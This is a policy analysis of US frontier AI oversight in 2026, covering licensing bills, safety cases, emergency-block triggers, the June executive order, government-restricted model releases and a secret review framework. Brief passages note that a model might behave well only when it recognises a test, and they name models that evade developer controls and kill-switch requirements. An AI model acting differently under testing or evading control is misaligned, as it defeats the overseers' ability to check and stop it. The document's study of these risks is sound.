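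A licensing agency with more money can hire more staff, but it cannot buy a test that nobody has invented. If the available tests detect only a fifth of dangerous models, the harm in the screening example must be 25 times as large as the cost of a hold. Better tests would also help every other instrument, since courts and auditors need them as much as licensing officials do. Salvador lists better tests among his most urgent recommendations, along with setting the requirements a model must meet before release and tracking who uses large amounts of computation.

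### The bills in Congress

Senator Hawley warned the 2023 hearing that agencies usually get captured, but two years later he and Senator Blumenthal proposed an approval scheme. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), developers could not put an advanced AI system on the market until it met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would also have the programme supply Congress with empirical data for its oversight of AI. Blumenthal had doubted in 2023 that an agency without its own experts could match the companies' scientists. The Department of Energy does employ its own scientists, since it runs nuclear weapons laboratories.

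Three more detailed bills followed in late 2026. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later. Representative Lori Trahan had meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues find that all three have a similar structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise evaluations.

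| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | FRONTIER (revised) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | The government can block a dangerous model |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Notable feature | A full licensing system | Powers over how fast capabilities may grow | No binding federal safety standards |

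The difference between approval and a power to block is greatest when the regulator is short of experts. Suppose it can examine 20 models a year and developers submit 30. If every model needs approval, ten have to wait, or officials approve some without examining them properly. If the regulator can only block models, ten go on sale unexamined. The shortage therefore harms developers more under MONITOR and the public more under FRONTIER.

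None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. But the July version of FRONTIER would have prohibited states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A federal regulator's mistakes can do more harm if it is the only regulator. If states can also act, a developer may have to satisfy several authorities with different views of what is safe.

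SAFE AI would reach furthest into companies' internal work. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, which closes the gap left by a licence that covers only releases. CAISI could also make developers limit the growth of capabilities and keep a specified amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Anderljung and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that developers avoid large jumps between generations of models. But there is no agreed unit for measuring such a jump, so officials would have to use a great deal of judgement.

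SAFE AI would be more discretionary at first, because the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, developers would be subject to the emergency power until July 2028 without most of the standards meant to make its use predictable.

Before he introduced his bill, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that placing independent monitors inside AI companies was one of the most promising suggestions, and that the law should require it. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) also asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits, but its main demand was that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. FRONTIER does not meet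 that demand. Developers may prefer it for that reason, but without published standards they are also less able to predict when the government will block a model.

Opponents blocked a more modest bill that would have given the government access to new models 45 days before release. Access alone does not give officials a veto, but it would let them look for dangers before using some other power. Developers could also plan for 45 days more easily than for a review with no fixed end. However, officials could find something on day 44 and have no time to investigate it.

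### Safety cases

Instead of setting a long list of requirements, a regulator can require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company writes it and the regulator looks for weaknesses. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

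Suppose a developer claims that offering a model through its own servers will not noticeably increase the risk of a biological attack. It might support this with three narrower claims: that novices get little useful help even when the model answers as fully as it can, that the model refuses nearly all dangerous requests, and that staff notice people who keep making them. The developer then supplies evidence for each claim, such as a trial with volunteers, the results of attempted attacks on the safeguards, and records of how quickly staff found test accounts.

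*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a disaster, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. Inability is the easiest to show, but the argument stops working as models improve. Good behaviour is much harder to prove, since a model might behave well only when it recognises a test.

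A safety case lets each developer choose its own precautions, which ordoliberals should like, and does not require officials to foresee every danger. But an official must still decide whether the argument is convincing, and a company can write a persuasive document about an unsafe product. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review in 2009 found its safety case full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of service must be safe. A regulator could guard against flawed safety cases by paying a separate team to argue that the product is dangerous.

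### Limits on the official's discretion

Published criteria limit discretion the most. A law can give every developer that meets them a right to a licence, as Hayek wanted for permits to sell poisons. However, the criteria may omit a danger. Lawmakers could let the regulator refuse a model because of an unlisted danger if it publishes a description of the danger and applies that description to every developer from then on. Only the first developer refused on that ground would then be taken by surprise.

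Deadlines prevent officials from refusing a model by doing nothing, but the rules must then specify what happens when time runs out. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell its drug if the FDA had not objected in time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more evidence, which restarted the clock.

When Congress introduced fees for drug applications in 1992, the FDA accepted target deadlines for its decisions. Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to need serious new warnings or to leave the market for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but the pattern is what one would expect if reviewers hurried. An AI regulator might do better with a short deadline that it can extend by giving written reasons.

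Reasons also make an appeal possible. American courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or if the agency ignored important evidence. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, they no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Developers lack these protections when officials act informally. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) records five senators' complaint that the administration's standards for judging models were opaque. A licensing law also needs fast hearings, because an appeal that takes a year is little use to a developer whose model will be out of date in six months.

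Emergency powers are the hardest to limit because an emergency may be something nobody foresaw. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have been the only federal official who could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could seek an expedited hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court in Washington. Congress would receive every order. A developer that disobeyed one would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

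Anthropic proposed a stricter limit in a draft bill shown to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

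A developer can understand this trigger and a court can check it. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The word "imminent" supports his objection well. Suppose evaluators find that a model would help thousands of people make a pathogen, but even the fastest would need two years. The expected harm is enormous, yet a court might decide that it is not imminent and allow the release. By the time the risk met the definition, people might have copied the model. The sponsors of SAFE AI also refer to a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so their emergency power could have the same gap until the bill's safety standards take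 effect.

The trigger should therefore depend on when the government loses its chance to prevent the harm, not on when the harm will happen. For a model that customers can download, that moment is the release. For one that stays on the developer's servers, officials can wait longer if the developer can switch it off. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require that the most powerful systems can be switched off, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

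## Oversight by voluntary agreement in the United States

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, but the federal government already influences when developers release their models and who may use them first, mostly by making requests. Under this negotiated oversight, no statute sets criteria for the requests, a deadline for officials to answer, or a route of appeal.

OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to federal testing in 2024. The Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

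### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to prepare, among other things, a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

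The other was a voluntary framework for reviewing these models. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, help officials choose "trusted partners" who may use the model early, and give the government access for up to 30 days. It can also give the government less time or no access. The order counts the 30 days back from release to the other trusted partners, although some news reports describe them as a period before public release. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then gave its partners three weeks, public release would come 51 days after the government first got access.

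A draft from May allowed up to 90 days for the review, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order says that it does not authorise a licensing requirement, so a developer that refuses a review breaks no law. It also says that it creates no right enforceable in court. A developer therefore cannot sue under the order if its model is delayed while a competitor's goes ahead.

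Developers that refuse may still be at a disadvantage. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), developers that cooperate can expect to gain credibility with banks, hospitals and government agencies. TechTarget adds that companies with government contracts may in practice have to take part.

### Two releases that the government held up

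Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the non-profit's lawsuit for documents about federal AI oversight, says the company had 90 minutes to comply and that the government had never before used this power to control access to an AI model.

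Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Officials had described a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, but only verbally. Anthropic replied that other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things without a workaround. The government first let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on 30 June.

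This was a legal order, not an agreement, but it showed other developers what the government could do. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The Information reported that Sam Altman told his staff that agreeing was the best way to get a wide release. According to Quartz (2026), he also wrote in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

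| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the government did | Issued an export control directive after release | Made a request before release |
| Start of the restriction | 12 June | 26 June |
| Who could use the model | At first nobody, then selected partners for Mythos 5 | About 20 approved companies at first |
| End of the restriction | 30 June, after 18 days | 9 July, after 13 days |

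CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested GPT-5.6 during those 13 days, while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration then gave OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

The oversight was voluntary in law but less so in practice. OpenAI said it had restricted the launch of its most powerful model because the government asked, and that it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". Some of the delay might have happened anyway, since OpenAI had planned two more weeks of security tests by its own staff (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). It is less clear whether the government's tests changed the model.

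In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun to decide which companies could use new models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves.

### Why a developer agrees

The government can persuade developers to hold back a release without clear power to block it, as long as refusing looks more expensive than agreeing. Suppose officials ask two developers to delay equally dangerous models by two weeks. Each developer earns $15 million a day from general sales. If a developer refuses, there is a 20 per cent chance that officials find a legal ground to take its model off the market for 60 days and cancel its government contracts. These figures are invented.

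| | Developer with government contracts | Developer without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of agreeing | 210 | 210 |
| Loss of 60 days' sales | 900 | 900 |
| Loss of contracts | 600 | 0 |
| Expected cost of refusing | 300 | 180 |
| Decision | Agrees | Refuses |

The developer that depends on the government agrees and the other refuses, although their models are equally dangerous. Officials could also ask the first developer for something else worth up to $90 million, even something unrelated to safety, and it would still agree.

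Now suppose a statute lets officials stop dangerous models, and a court quickly overturns most orders that lack good grounds. An order has an 80 per cent chance of surviving if the model is dangerous and a 5 per cent chance if it is safe. Refusing to delay a dangerous model then costs the two developers an expected $1,200 million and $720 million, so both agree to delay. Refusing to delay a safe model costs them an expected $75 million and $45 million, so both refuse. The right of appeal therefore affects what officials can get developers to agree to, even if no developer appeals.

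### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline and discussed it with selected companies three days later. They did not plan to publish it, and only participating companies would learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

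According to people familiar with the framework who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, it calls for a review only of closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and only of those among the best at hacking. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that this would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not have to take part. Developers and officials could also disagree about which models are "state-of-the-art". Executives told the newspaper that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem.

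The exemption for American open models is hard to defend on safety grounds. Because nobody can recall downloaded copies, a check before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The administration may have wanted to help American companies compete with Chinese developers of open models. Nvidia, which publishes open models, had staff at the August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met the president the week before. These contacts don't show that Nvidia obtained the exemption by lobbying, but the government has not had to give its reasons in public, as it would have to for a published rule.

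In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions. These developers have to guess whether officials will expect to see their models, how long officials will take and what they will want to know, while OpenAI knows the answers and can plan its launch around them.

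Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the campaign, compares AI with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. Protect Democracy went to court on 1 September to obtain the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part and the criteria for choosing partners. The government soon released 132 pages. Gary Marcus, who had called for an approval process at the 2023 Senate hearing, judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the pages revealed very little. The government later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

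### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether those models behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems. They also promised outside assessments and review by an independent board committee. The government announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

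A task force called the Super Intelligence Force now follows up on these promises. It has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The task force adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

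The September text had no dates. On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Date | What each company has promised |
| --- | --- |
| End of December 2026 | Have a team of its own that watches over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
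| End of December 2026 | Make public a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

These dates are early compared with Illinois, which does not require audits until January 2028. However, the companies have promised only to hire an auditor by the end of December, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December for an audit the following autumn.

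A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the agreement, but it may displease officials who could review its next model. Other laws could give the promises some force. A company that falsely claims in public to have an auditor may be deceiving customers or investors. If a large developer writes the commitments into its safety framework and then breaks them, California can seek a penalty.

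### Who does the testing

These agreements depend heavily on the testers, because outsiders see little of their work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the executive order. Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about the reported halt (Office of Senator Budd (2026)).

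The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News carried the story as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department.

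The centre never had the independence of a court, since the commerce secretary is also a political appointee. The White House has good reasons to want test results quickly, but developers lobby it too. If a scientist finds a serious weakness in a model whose developer is on good terms with the president, she may have to explain it first to people who would prefer a different result. A company out of favour would worry that officials want its model to do badly. Publishing the findings would let others check for either kind of bias, although officials would have to remove details that could help an attacker.

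The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps set up the classified tests, has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (relayed in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had told the government first. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against anyone using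 their models to develop new attacks.

The case for an informal request is unusually good here, because attackers might have learned where to look from a public procedure, and a legislature could hardly have written a rule for this discovery in advance. But the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so it can benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about. Eucken's state railway had the same kind of conflict of interest. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

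Secrecy is also possible under a statute. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid an inventor to publish a patent application if publication would endanger national security. Each secrecy order normally lasts a year unless the government renews it, and the inventor can appeal and claim compensation. A similar law could cover dangerous research results from AI companies.

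### Speed, secrecy and equal treatment

Defenders of negotiated oversight can point to its speed. The administration designed a review process in two months, while Congress was still debating bills. It tested GPT-5.6 and let the restrictions end within two weeks, much faster than the four-month review in the licensing example. Defenders can also point to its flexibility, since officials can ask about a danger that no statute mentions and drop the request when tests show that the danger is small.

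The same flexibility makes planning difficult for developers. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry longed for the regulation of the Biden years. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It warned that new releases would stop across the industry if officials treated every narrow way around a model's safeguards as they had treated the one in Fable's.

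Keeping the tests secret is easy to justify, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the government. Secrecy about the procedure is much harder to justify, because the government could publish who must take part, how long a review lasts and how it chooses partners without revealing the tests. Yet a White House official told reporters in August that although the framework was unclassified, this did not mean "we are going to broadcast" it.

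An ordoliberal would have little objection to testing, since Eucken accepted limits on firms that endanger outsiders. He would focus on the complaints about unequal treatment and favours. When officials choose the first 20 customers for a new model, they take over part of what Eucken called the economic process. If one bank can use the model to find flaws in its software two weeks before its competitor, it gains an advantage it did not earn by serving customers better. Security may justify giving banks access before other businesses, but it less obviously justifies favouring one bank over another.

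He would also be uneasy about Huang's remark, after the September meeting, that developers are "moving together as one". The German state could easily direct cartels because their members already acted together. The Joint Commitment covers audits and internal controls, not prices or output. The comparison with cartels would therefore become serious only if the task force began to coordinate release dates or customers.

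So far there is better evidence of unequal treatment than of officials trading favours. The reported exemption for open models, the private briefings and the choice of early customers all treated companies differently. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request within two weeks of each other, although the difference may be because Fable was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. None of these reports shows an official being lenient in return for a favour. But because the criteria are secret, it would be hard for outsiders to tell such leniency from an ordinary decision.

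Hayek would have put more weight on the courts. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who says the government has turned existing powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". It lacks the hearings and appeals that a licensing statute would normally provide. OpenAI had no order to challenge, because it had agreed. Anthropic did have an order to challenge, but export control law exempts such decisions from most judicial review. The controls also ended after 18 days, before an ordinary lawsuit would have finished. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress other people's speech. A developer might try to extend that ruling to model releases, but it may hesitate to sue the government that will review its next model.
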